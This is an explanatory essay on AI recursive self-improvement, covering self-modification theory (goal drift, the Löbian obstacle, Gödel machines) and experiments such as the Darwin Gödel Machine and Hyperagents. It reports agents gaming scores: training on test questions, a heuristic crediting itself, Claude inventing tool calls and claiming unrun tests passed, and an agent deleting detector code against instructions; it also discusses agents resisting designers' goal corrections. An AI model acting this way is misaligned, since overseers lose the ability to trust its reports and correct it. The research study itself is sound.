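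People may still do a lot of work to support AI agents. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes an entry in a contest to write fast GPU kernels. AI agents searched for better code, while people chose the goal, built the tests and collected reference material. When progress stalled, they switched between GPT and Claude models or had several agents debate the problem.

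The score also has to measure what people want. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes agents in a test called PostTrainBench that were supposed to improve a language model through further training. Some trained it on the test questions, and others downloaded a model that someone else had already improved. This is easier to prevent with kernels, because a program can compare the output with the correct answer and time the run, although these checks can also have loopholes.

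### A fast part in a slow process

A large improvement to one component can have a small effect on the whole, as Amdahl's law implies. *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* reports that the 23 per cent faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so this one must have accounted for about a twentieth of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent.

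Suppose a company takes twenty weeks to develop a model and spends six of them on the main training run. If it made that run 52 times as fast, the six weeks would shrink to less than a day. Collecting data, testing ideas and evaluating the finished model would still take fourteen weeks, so development would be only about 1.4 times as fast. The company could do better by using the faster program for its smaller experiments too, or by training a much larger model in the original six weeks.

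Small savings can also add up. About seventy successive savings of 1 per cent would halve the training time. An AI that finds one a week would do this in sixteen months, provided it doesn't run out of savings to find.

### How to spend the saving

Suppose engineers find a way to run a model with a tenth of the computation. Their company can then run ten times as many copies on the same chips, or let each copy write ten times as many tokens per answer. If the new method also shortens the chain of calculations behind each token, the company may be able to make each copy faster instead.

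Metacritic Capital, an investment newsletter, argues that the last option could drive recursive self-improvement. Cheaper tokens make longer reasoning affordable, and the company trains the next model on the better answers that result. This is plausible where answers are easy to check, but Metacritic Capital doubts that there will always be enough interesting things left to discover.

The company can use a saving in training to train a smarter successor, but the saving doesn't make the existing model faster. To choose between a smarter model and more copies, the company needs to know how much research a smarter model would do.

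Using the median assumptions in his model, Tom Davidson roughly estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute for training makes AI researchers about four times as productive. If training becomes ten times more efficient each year, a company could get that increase from one year of better software. Davidson based this estimate on how much recent models gained from small increases in ability, and assumed that later increases would help by the same proportion.

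He then checked it against a survey of AI researchers and an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt. The researchers judged that a laboratory staffed entirely by top experts would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by median researchers. Greenblatt had estimated how much effective compute it takes to get from a weaker human expert to a stronger one, and the figures imply an increase of roughly 200-fold. A sixfold speedup over that range is only about a 2.2-fold speedup for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

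Part of the difference comes from how the company spends the computation. Greenblatt assumed some of it would go to extra copies and faster thinking, so his figure would be higher if all of it went into quality. The two calculations also rely on different evidence, one on gains between AI models and the other on differences between people. Neither measures what happens when an AI becomes better than every human researcher. Davidson suspects the gains could be larger beyond that point, because such an AI could easily make discoveries that nobody before it had been able to make.

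With the λ of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden used, ten times as many copies provide about four times as much useful labour. A smarter model is then worth about as much as the extra copies on Davidson's first estimate, and about half as much on the second. Davidson thought it seemed wrong that more copies would be the better choice, and took this as a sign that the second estimate might be too low. Ten times the thinking speed would provide ten times the labour, but only savings that shorten the model's own calculations can make it think faster.

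## Why self-modification is harder than ordinary code optimisation

An AI agent that speeds up a kernel can check its work by confirming that the new kernel gives the same results as the old one. It can't check improvements to its own judgement this way, because they are meant to change the results.

### A sorting routine and a judge of research ideas

Suppose an AI system contains two programs. One sorts lists of numbers, and the other reads proposals for experiments and predicts which will succeed.

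One sentence can specify a sorting routine: the output must contain the same numbers as the input, with none smaller than the one before it. If an engineer writes a faster version, a computer can run both versions on a million random lists and compare the results. Ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so the computer can also test every ordering. The engineer may also be able to prove that the faster version is correct for lists of any length. After that, only the running time matters, and a clock can measure it.

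A new version of the judge is useful only if it disagrees with the old one about some proposals, and researchers then have to run experiments to find out which is right. Suppose the old judge is right about 60 per cent of proposals, the new one is right about 65 per cent, and they disagree about one proposal in five. The new judge is then right in 62.5 per cent of the disagreements. Researchers would have to test about 120 disputed proposals to have a good chance of detecting this advantage. If each test requires a two-week training run, the tests would take one machine more than four and a half years.

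Testing judgement on past experiments takes fewer resources, because their results are already known. But people only tried the ideas they thought were worth trying, and better judgement might be most useful for recognising good ideas that everyone rejected. An AI system may also have read about the old experiments during training, and could remember the results without having better judgement.

Hall reports a similar explanation for the decline of "automatic programming", an early field that tried to make programs write other programs. According to the computer scientist Lou Steinberg, when a specification is much simpler than the program, understanding it can require any amount of knowledge about the real world. Sorting is an exception because its specification refers only to numbers. "Choose the experiments that will succeed" is just as short, but checking whether a program meets it requires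 knowing a great deal about experiments.

A change is not difficult just because a system makes it to its own code. A system that speeds up its own sorting routine is doing ordinary code optimisation, like a compiler that compiles itself.

### Judging an edit with the faculties it would improve

Unlike a sorting routine, which plays no part in checking whether its replacement is correct, a system that judges research ideas might also judge proposals to change itself, since those are research ideas too. If the system undervalues ideas that take a long time to pay off, and the correction to this fault would also take a long time to pay off, the system will tend to reject the correction.

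*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that an agent may not fully understand itself or its goals. Hall describes an argument that implies a further difficulty. Any learning system has to make assumptions about what a good answer looks like, and the fastest learners make the strongest assumptions. Strong assumptions also make a system more likely to get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse, even though a very different design would be better.

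A system also cannot work out in advance everything that a smarter version of itself would do. If you could predict every move of a better chess player, you could play just as well. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), whose title refers to Vernor Vinge, discusses how an agent could still reason reliably about far more intelligent versions of itself. A wiki entry of the same name gives the example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute. She doesn't know what she will think, but she expects her thoughts to be about winning. An agent that improves itself needs the same kind of general confidence in its successor.

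The value of an edit also depends on the edits that follow it. Suppose one edit raises a system's test score by five points. Another leaves the score unchanged but reorganises the code, which makes possible ten later edits worth one point each. A test run today would score the first edit higher, although the second leads to twice the gain. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) notes that for a machine that learns throughout its life, directly testing a behaviour's full value could take its whole life, so it could test only one behaviour and would have no time left to use the result.

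### Weights are not readable code

An engineer can read a sorting routine line by line and find the line that wastes time. A language model's weights are billions of numbers, with no labels to show which ones help it judge research ideas. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern connected with a behaviour and adjust it, but the same weights usually contribute to many other abilities.

Most improvements are therefore made by changing the training code or the data. People and AI systems can read both, but they usually have to train a model to find out how a change affects its abilities. The results are also noisy, because two runs of the same training program can produce models with different scores if they start from different random weights. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of one point, and a new method adds half a point on average. Researchers would need about 63 runs each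 of the old and new methods to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Karpathy's agent could make hundreds of attempts because it was training a tiny model, but a tiny model cannot judge research proposals, so it can't be used to test changes to that ability.

The original picture of a seed AI, which reads and rewrites its own source code, therefore describes current systems poorly. However, the scaffold and the training code are ordinary programs, which an AI system can improve without understanding its weights. Weights thus do not prevent recursive self-improvement, but they make many rounds of it slower and more expensive.

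Errors are also more dangerous in the part of a system that checks new edits. A separate test will probably catch a bug in a new sorting routine, but a bug in the checker may let through another bad edit, which may damage the checker further. Braun's chess program got into a similar spiral with its unreliable labels, and Braun had to correct the fault from outside.

### When the goal changes with the code

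A faster sorting routine has the same purpose as the old one, but a system that can change any part of itself might also change its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would choose to do this.

In one thought experiment, an intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, is this reward. The agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome a score of 1.

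Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it gives each step 90 per cent of the weight of the step before, so a steady score of x per step is worth 10x in total. It now earns 0.5 per step on average, but would earn only 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess. The table shows what the change is worth to each of the three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues describe.

| Agent | Goal it uses to score the future | Who it assumes will choose its moves | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
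|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new goal | Makes no difference here | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present goal | Its present self | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present goal | Its changed self | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because the new goal will give every outcome a perfect score. The ignorant agent does not predict that the change will affect its later moves, so it is indifferent between changing its goal and keeping it. It might change its goal or damage its own circuits by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would play bad chess after the change. It judges that outcome by its current goal, so it keeps that goal.

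*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that a realistic agent would not modify itself if it required every modification to bring a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues extended this to agents that break ties arbitrarily. They proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy for its goal, every policy it switches to will also choose the best actions for that goal. The designers therefore don't have to punish self-modification. Such a punishment would also discourage harmless changes, such as making the code faster.

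The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. A real system may try to preserve its goal and still change it through an edit whose effects it did not foresee. This gap is serious for language models because they have no separate line of code for the utility function. Whatever goals they have are in the same weights as their abilities, so a training run meant to improve the abilities can change the goals too.

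Keeping the original goal isn't always good either. If the designers specified it wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. An agent meant to learn better values over time may modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since this leaves the agent's utility function unchanged.

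### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a theoretical design for a system that makes only changes it can prove worthwhile. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher has a set of axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. The machine can rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after it proves a statement of this form:

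expected utility if it makes the rewrite at time t > expected utility if it does not

A machine that declines a rewrite keeps searching, so the value of declining includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. The proof therefore has to show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. It also has to count the effect on later improvements, because a rewrite that brings a quick reward but ruins the proof searcher would lower the machine's expected utility over its remaining lifetime. Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes "globally optimal", though only relative to the axioms and the initial proof-search method.

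Some rewrites are easy to justify. If the machine finds a way to double the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher, it may be easy to prove that the time saved over a long lifetime outweighs the time spent on the edit, without calculating the exact utility of making the edit or leaving the code alone. It is harder to prove that a new method of judging research ideas is better, because the machine would need axioms about which ideas are likely to succeed. Schmidhuber allows axioms about probabilities, so the machine wouldn't need certainty about each experiment. But its proof would be only as good as its assumptions about the world, and nobody knows how to write adequate ones for AI research.

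The design doesn't always make the machine more intelligent. If the greatest reward comes from pressing a lever as quickly as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, even if the improvement would work. Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, because people often adopt improvements without a proof. AI companies use the transformer because it did better in experiments, without first needing a proof that it would.

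Finding a proof may also take too long. The initial searcher tries programs that write proofs and gives more time to the shorter ones. If there are ten possible instructions, each program of twenty instructions gets about one part in 10^20 of the time. If one of these programs needed a thousand steps to write a useful proof, the search would take around 10^23 steps to produce it, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. The machine could speed up its own search, but it would first have to prove that the change was useful. Its designer could also start with a better searcher.

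### Why an agent cannot prove that its successor is trustworthy

Suppose that an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system S, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule, also using S. The agent can't predict each of the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will have proved each one safe. It seems to follow that every action will be safe.

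The last step requires the agent to prove, within S, that if S proves an action safe, the action really is safe. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that this is generally impossible. His theorem applies to any statement P:

If S proves "if S proves P, then P is true", then S proves P.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if S can prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. If S could prove this for every statement, it could do so for 2 + 2 = 5, and would therefore also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

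The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if S proves L, then P is true", and assume that S proves "if S proves P, then P is true".

1. Suppose S proves L. S can check that proof, so it also proves that it has proved L. Together with L, this gives a proof of P.
2. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves P".
3. By assumption, S also proves "if S proves P, then P is true". Combining the two gives "if S proves L, then P is true".
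4. That sentence is L, so S has now proved L. By the first step, S proves P.

The theorem leaves open whether the successor is safe, and an outside observer might have good reason to trust it. But the agent cannot prove that it is safe by the argument above. The same obstacle arises if the agent wants to build an exact copy of itself or to rely on what it will prove tomorrow.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the "Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same. They called this "tiling" because the agents form a repeating pattern. The obstacle also complicates Schmidhuber's example of a faster proof searcher. To prove that faster searching is useful, the machine needs a reason to believe that the rewrites it finds later will be good, and its reason is that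 it will have proved that they are.

### Ways around the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its parent. If an agent uses a proof system S plus the axiom that everything S proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses S. But that successor cannot trust another agent that uses S, so one added axiom extends trust by only one generation. An agent with ten layers of such axioms could approve a chain of ten successors, but each generation would be able to prove less than the last.

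This decline is avoidable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The obstacle therefore isn't absolute for agents that reason by proof, but the constructions don't give an engineer a way to compare two sets of weights.

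*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* also considers a successor that thinks but never acts. The original agent uses the successor's reasoning and decides for itself what to do. For a self-modifying machine, this amounts to a ban on rewriting certain parts of its code. The successor can become much better at finding proofs, since a proof is often easier to check than to find. But the protected part can never improve, and it may become a bottleneck if the successor proposes actions faster than the original can review them.

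Another option is to change the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three rules about what a system can prove about its own proofs, and on sentences that refer to themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle and become inconsistent once they allow such sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem and still reasonably model human knowledge and belief. Such changes have drawbacks. For example, if we drop the rule that an agent which knows something also knows that it knows it, the agent may have good grounds for an action without being able to recognise them.

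Some repairs help an agent trust its own records but not other agents. The forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes a system that can rely on conclusions it wrote earlier in a notebook. It marks how many layers of proof separate it from each conclusion and then ignores the marks. When it observes a copy of itself, it can prove that the copy had a proof of safety with some number of layers, but not which number, so it still doesn't trust the copy.

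An agent could also accept high probability instead of requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors, but the paper sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines one of the paper's assumptions, that an agent knows what choice its future self will consider best. If the agent can be wrong about this by some amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount, and the agent may see a small advantage in changing itself. The full guarantee returns only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

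The probabilistic approach seems most relevant to current AI, because no language model proves that its actions are safe before it takes them. People don't either, yet they can often predict their own future decisions well enough to make plans. The Löbian obstacle therefore limits certainty, and it would stop self-improvement only in a system that never acted without a proof.

### Copy, test and revert

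Most engineers would test a change rather than ask for a proof. They would edit a copy of the system and keep the original if the copy turned out worse. They could also train a separate successor and leave the existing system unchanged.

Schmidhuber had used a version of this approach before he designed the Gödel machine. His "success-story algorithm" occasionally reviews a program's changes to itself and undoes those that have not been followed by a higher rate of reward. If a program earned two points an hour before a change, the algorithm keeps the change if the program has earned three an hour since, but undoes it if the program has earned only one and a half. Because the algorithm counts everything earned since the change, a change also gets credit for making later changes more successful. Schmidhuber considered this theoretically much weaker than proof, since a change that has helped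 so far may not be the best one available.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a more recent system that replaces proof with tests. The system modifies the code of AI agents, scores each new agent on a set of tasks, and adds agents to a growing archive. The archive lets it return to an earlier version and develop that version in another direction, so it need not depend on a single line of improvements.

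These methods deal with some of the difficulties very well. A bad edit cannot damage the original if it affects only a copy, and the program that runs the tests can stay outside the system it tests. Engineers can compare two models by their answers without understanding either set of weights. They also don't need to solve the Löbian obstacle, since they rely on evidence rather than proof.

But researchers still need a standard for testing a copy. To compare two judges of research ideas, they have to run those 120 experiments or find a substitute they trust. If the substitute is another model's opinion, any blind spot the two models share will remain hidden. Separate copies also let a company run noisy experiments in parallel, but it still needs the chips to run them on.

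Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that an edited system fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble the situations the system will face in use. Small risks add up if a system changes itself often. If each edit has a one in a thousand chance of causing serious harm that the tests miss, the chance that a thousand edits cause no such harm is about 37 per cent.

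A changed goal may be the hardest fault to find by testing. A test of programming ability shows whether a system can write good code, but a system with a new goal might do equally well because writing good code serves that goal too. Testers could look for signs of the change in other situations, but they would have to know which ones to try. Reverting the code cannot undo anything the system has already done in the world, and it works only while somebody can still switch back to the old version.

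An agent that builds a separate successor avoids damaging itself, but it still has to decide whether to trust the successor. *Embedded Agency* argues that an agent's future self is just another part of the environment. The agent therefore faces the same question whether it edits itself or builds something new. People also face this question when they build an AI system to pursue their goals, and it is harder to answer when the successor is more intelligent than whoever has to check it.

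## What programs that rewrite themselves have achieved

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves. In most of the recent experiments, a language model edits the scaffold around it while its weights stay the same. The system then tests each new version, usually on programming problems.

### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976. The program consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that it could edit. Some were about a subject such as chip design, and others were about how to use and change heuristics, so Eurisko could also edit the rules it used for editing.

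Lenat later said that nothing good came of Eurisko for the first five years. Its best-known success was in 1981, when he used it to design the fleet that won the national championship of a game in which players build warships on a fixed budget. The organisers changed the rules, and another Eurisko fleet won in 1982. Lenat had sifted the program's ideas as it ran and gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit, so the wins don't show how much the self-editing contributed.

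One heuristic earned a high rating without doing anything useful. It looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of rules responsible for them.

Eurisko did not keep improving. Someone had to write down the knowledge it needed for each new subject, and Lenat's frustration with this work led him to start Cyc, a project to encode general knowledge by hand.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

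A language model already has much of the knowledge that Lenat had to supply. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way to score it, prompts the model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. It can also take its own code as input. An improver's score is the average score of the programs it produces. The improver changes, but the model and the scoring stay fixed.

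The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string is labeled according to whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even, but some of the labels are wrong. The program sees labeled examples and has to predict the correct labels for new strings. Over the first few rounds of self-improvement, the average score on new puzzles rose with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

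GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use search methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good candidates. One rewritten improver had previously been used only on the bit puzzle, but it also beat the original on five new tasks. It scored 75 per cent on a standard logic problem, compared with 21 per cent for the original, but only 22.1 per cent, compared with 20.6, on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

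The number of model calls grows quickly with this method because each round contains a search within a search. If an improver may call the model ten times per problem, and a round tests ten candidate improvers on five problems, the tests alone can take 500 calls. Zelikman and colleagues first put the limits on calls in the improver's prompt. Rewriting removed these instructions from later versions and introduced attempts to cheat the score, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring.

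### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let agents edit their entire scaffold. The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools. One ran commands, and the other viewed and edited files but could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
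3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The agents could not change the models' weights, the tests, or the rules for running the archive and choosing parents. For an agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

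1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves half of its tasks but has nine children has a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves only a fifth but has no children has a weight of 0.047, so it is almost as likely to become a parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. That run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The run on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, used the cheaper model o3-mini. The share solved rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, a gain about a third smaller.

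Some agents learned to view part of a file and replace a single piece of text. Others made several attempts at a task and asked a model to choose the best. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent did worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three altered versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
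|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The original agent made every edit in one version of the system, so there was no recursion because the agents it produced could not help with later edits. This version still achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 it gained on Polyglot. Recursion therefore contributed at most 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, and the full system also cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench. Spending more on the version without recursion might have narrowed the gap, although that version had largely stopped improving well before the end.

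The archive mattered even more. Without one, a bad edit damages every later version. When the system ran without its archive, it gained three points on one benchmark and none on the other.

### How an agent gamed its score

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the agents. When its input became very long, Claude sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

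The researchers inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If a marker also appeared in the text that Claude wrote, Claude must have been imitating a tool call. The best possible score was 2, for an agent that never imitated a tool call and used tools in every call.

After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 by honest means, such as detecting and removing invented tool calls. Another scored 2 after only two edits in its line of descent, by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Claude could still invent tool calls, but the detector could not catch them without the recorded markers. This happened even though the code that calculated the score was hidden from the agents. When they could see that code, this kind of cheating was more common.

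The main experiment may also have leaked answers, because when o1 proposed improvements on SWE-bench, it could see the private tests that determined whether a task was solved. Zhang and colleagues read the edits and found no answers copied from the tests. Copied answers also would not explain why their agents did better on a benchmark they had never seen.

### Choosing which version to edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine tends to choose high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that good programmers are also good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44 across two search methods and two benchmarks, so an agent's own score accounted for only about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score.

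The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by the combined test results of its lineage, which includes the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of its 20 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 80. Agent B passes 8 of 20, and its descendants pass 48 of 80. A has the better individual score, but B's lineage has passed 56 tests out of 100 and A's only 32, so the system would usually edit B next.

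Lineage scores correlated with the best later result at 0.78 and 0.63. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing that result to avoid counting it on both sides of the correlation. Part of the advantage probably comes from more data, since a lineage has many more test results than one agent. When they weighted every agent equally, regardless of how many tests its estimate was based on, the correlation on SWE-bench fell to 0.51. The finding still supports the worry that testing an edit's immediate effect misses its effect on later edits.

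Wang and colleagues ran three systems from the same starting agent, with 800 test attempts each. The starting agent solved 40 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks.

| System | Best agent | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, an earlier self-editing agent | 50.0% | Stopped by repeated errors |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 hours |

The last two scores differ by only two tasks out of 60. The time saving is more impressive, but it came partly from running tests in parallel and giving up early on weak agents.

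Testing on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350, so researchers have a strong incentive to learn more from each test. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share what they learn. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the worst of its five best agents scored 58.3 per cent, one task in sixty more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, which scored 56.7 per cent.

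*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that builds the next agent by reasoning about candidates' code instead of testing them on tasks. This saves money, but the system judges its edits with the same ability it is trying to improve.

### Editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve, and the agents could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts this step into the code that agents can edit. Each "hyperagent" contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The models' weights, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

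This matters most outside programming. Getting better at programming may help a system edit its own code, but getting better at reviewing scientific papers does not. The researchers therefore had the system predict which papers conferences had accepted and design rewards for training a simulated robot. They ran each version five times and took the median result.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
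|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The starting agent scored zero in paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format and the scores exaggerate the improvement. The difference between hyperagents and the system adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but hyperagents did not need to be adapted by hand.

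The researchers then tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving things in general. They took hyperagents from the first two tasks and gave them 50 rounds on a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The meta agents could not change during these rounds, so any difference between them must have come from what they had already learned.

| What the researchers transferred | Gain after 50 rounds |
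|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The task agents had learned little that helped with grading mathematics, but the meta agents had learned how to organise a search. For example, they had written code to track scores across versions and kept notes on what had and hadn't worked. In one note, they recorded that an edit had made the reviewer accept far too many papers.

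This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a system got better at making improvements. But the starting meta agent was very weak. In a typical run, it could not even correct the answer format in 50 rounds. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing and ran the search for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there is little sign that it improved the system's final performance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

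### Faster, better, or better at improving

None of these experiments was designed to make an agent think faster. The best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine cost more to run than the original, partly because some of them made several attempts at each task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less processor time, but its human designers achieved this by writing a more efficient search.

All of the recent systems got better at the tasks they practised on, but not all of this improvement is a gain in quality. An agent that tries three times and keeps the best answer has used more steps, and repeated attempts alone can greatly increase the share of software bugs a model fixes. A tool that replaces one line of a file is a better example of a gain in quality, because the agent no longer has to write out the rest of the file.

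A fair comparison would give the original agent as much computation as the rewritten one. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study that made such a comparison. With equal feedback and equal computation for answering, automatic changes to the scaffold did not consistently beat giving the model more computation per task. The improvements also carried over poorly to tasks outside the search. These results seriously challenge the headline scores, which mostly compare a starting agent that uses little computation with a final one that uses more.

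*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) says the important question for recursive self-improvement is whether an edit changes how the system makes the next one. Hyperagents meet this criterion most clearly. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides weaker evidence. In that system, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent made every edit. The figure was also 33 per cent when agents edited themselves but the system kept no archive, so self-editing helped only when the system could go back to earlier versions.

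### Other tasks and other models

If an agent has found generally useful tools, they should still help when engineers replace the model inside it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the best agent from each of their two searches.

| Benchmark and model | Original agent | Rewritten agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
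| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the rewritten agent helped the newer Claude model even more than the model used during the rewriting. The original tools had apparently limited both models. On Polyglot, the gain almost disappeared with either Claude model, so most of the edits probably addressed weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

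Each agent also outscored the original on the other's benchmark, though by very different amounts. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent from the Polyglot search. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20 per cent for the original.

Wang and colleagues found a moderate gain on new tasks. In a longer search on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 test attempts, their best agent's score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On the 207 tasks in SWE-bench Lite that were outside the search, it solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for its ancestor and 39.6 per cent for a leading scaffold designed by people. When they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, it solved 47.8 per cent, one task fewer than the best human-designed system. "Human-level" in the paper's title therefore means that the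 scaffold was about as good as those designed by people, not that the agent could program as well as a person.

### The limit set by the model

If the model is fixed, a scaffold can remove obstacles and organise the work, but it still relies on the model's judgement. Improvement should therefore slow once the worst obstacles are gone. The two searches by Wang and colleagues fit this pattern. A simple starting agent gained 17 points from 800 test attempts, while a stronger one gained 8 points from 8,000, though the comparison is rough because the second search used more tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also describes saturation of the agent's framework as a critical negative result for SICA.

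Switching to a better model raised the score on Polyglot slightly more than rewriting the scaffold did. After 80 rounds of rewriting, the best agent with o3-mini solved 30.7 per cent of the tasks. The unmodified original agent solved 32 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models can make some work on scaffolds unnecessary, though they expect harder tasks to keep requiring external memory, advanced tools and ways to check answers. They also leave open whether their system would have continued to improve after 80 rounds.

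### Changing the weights

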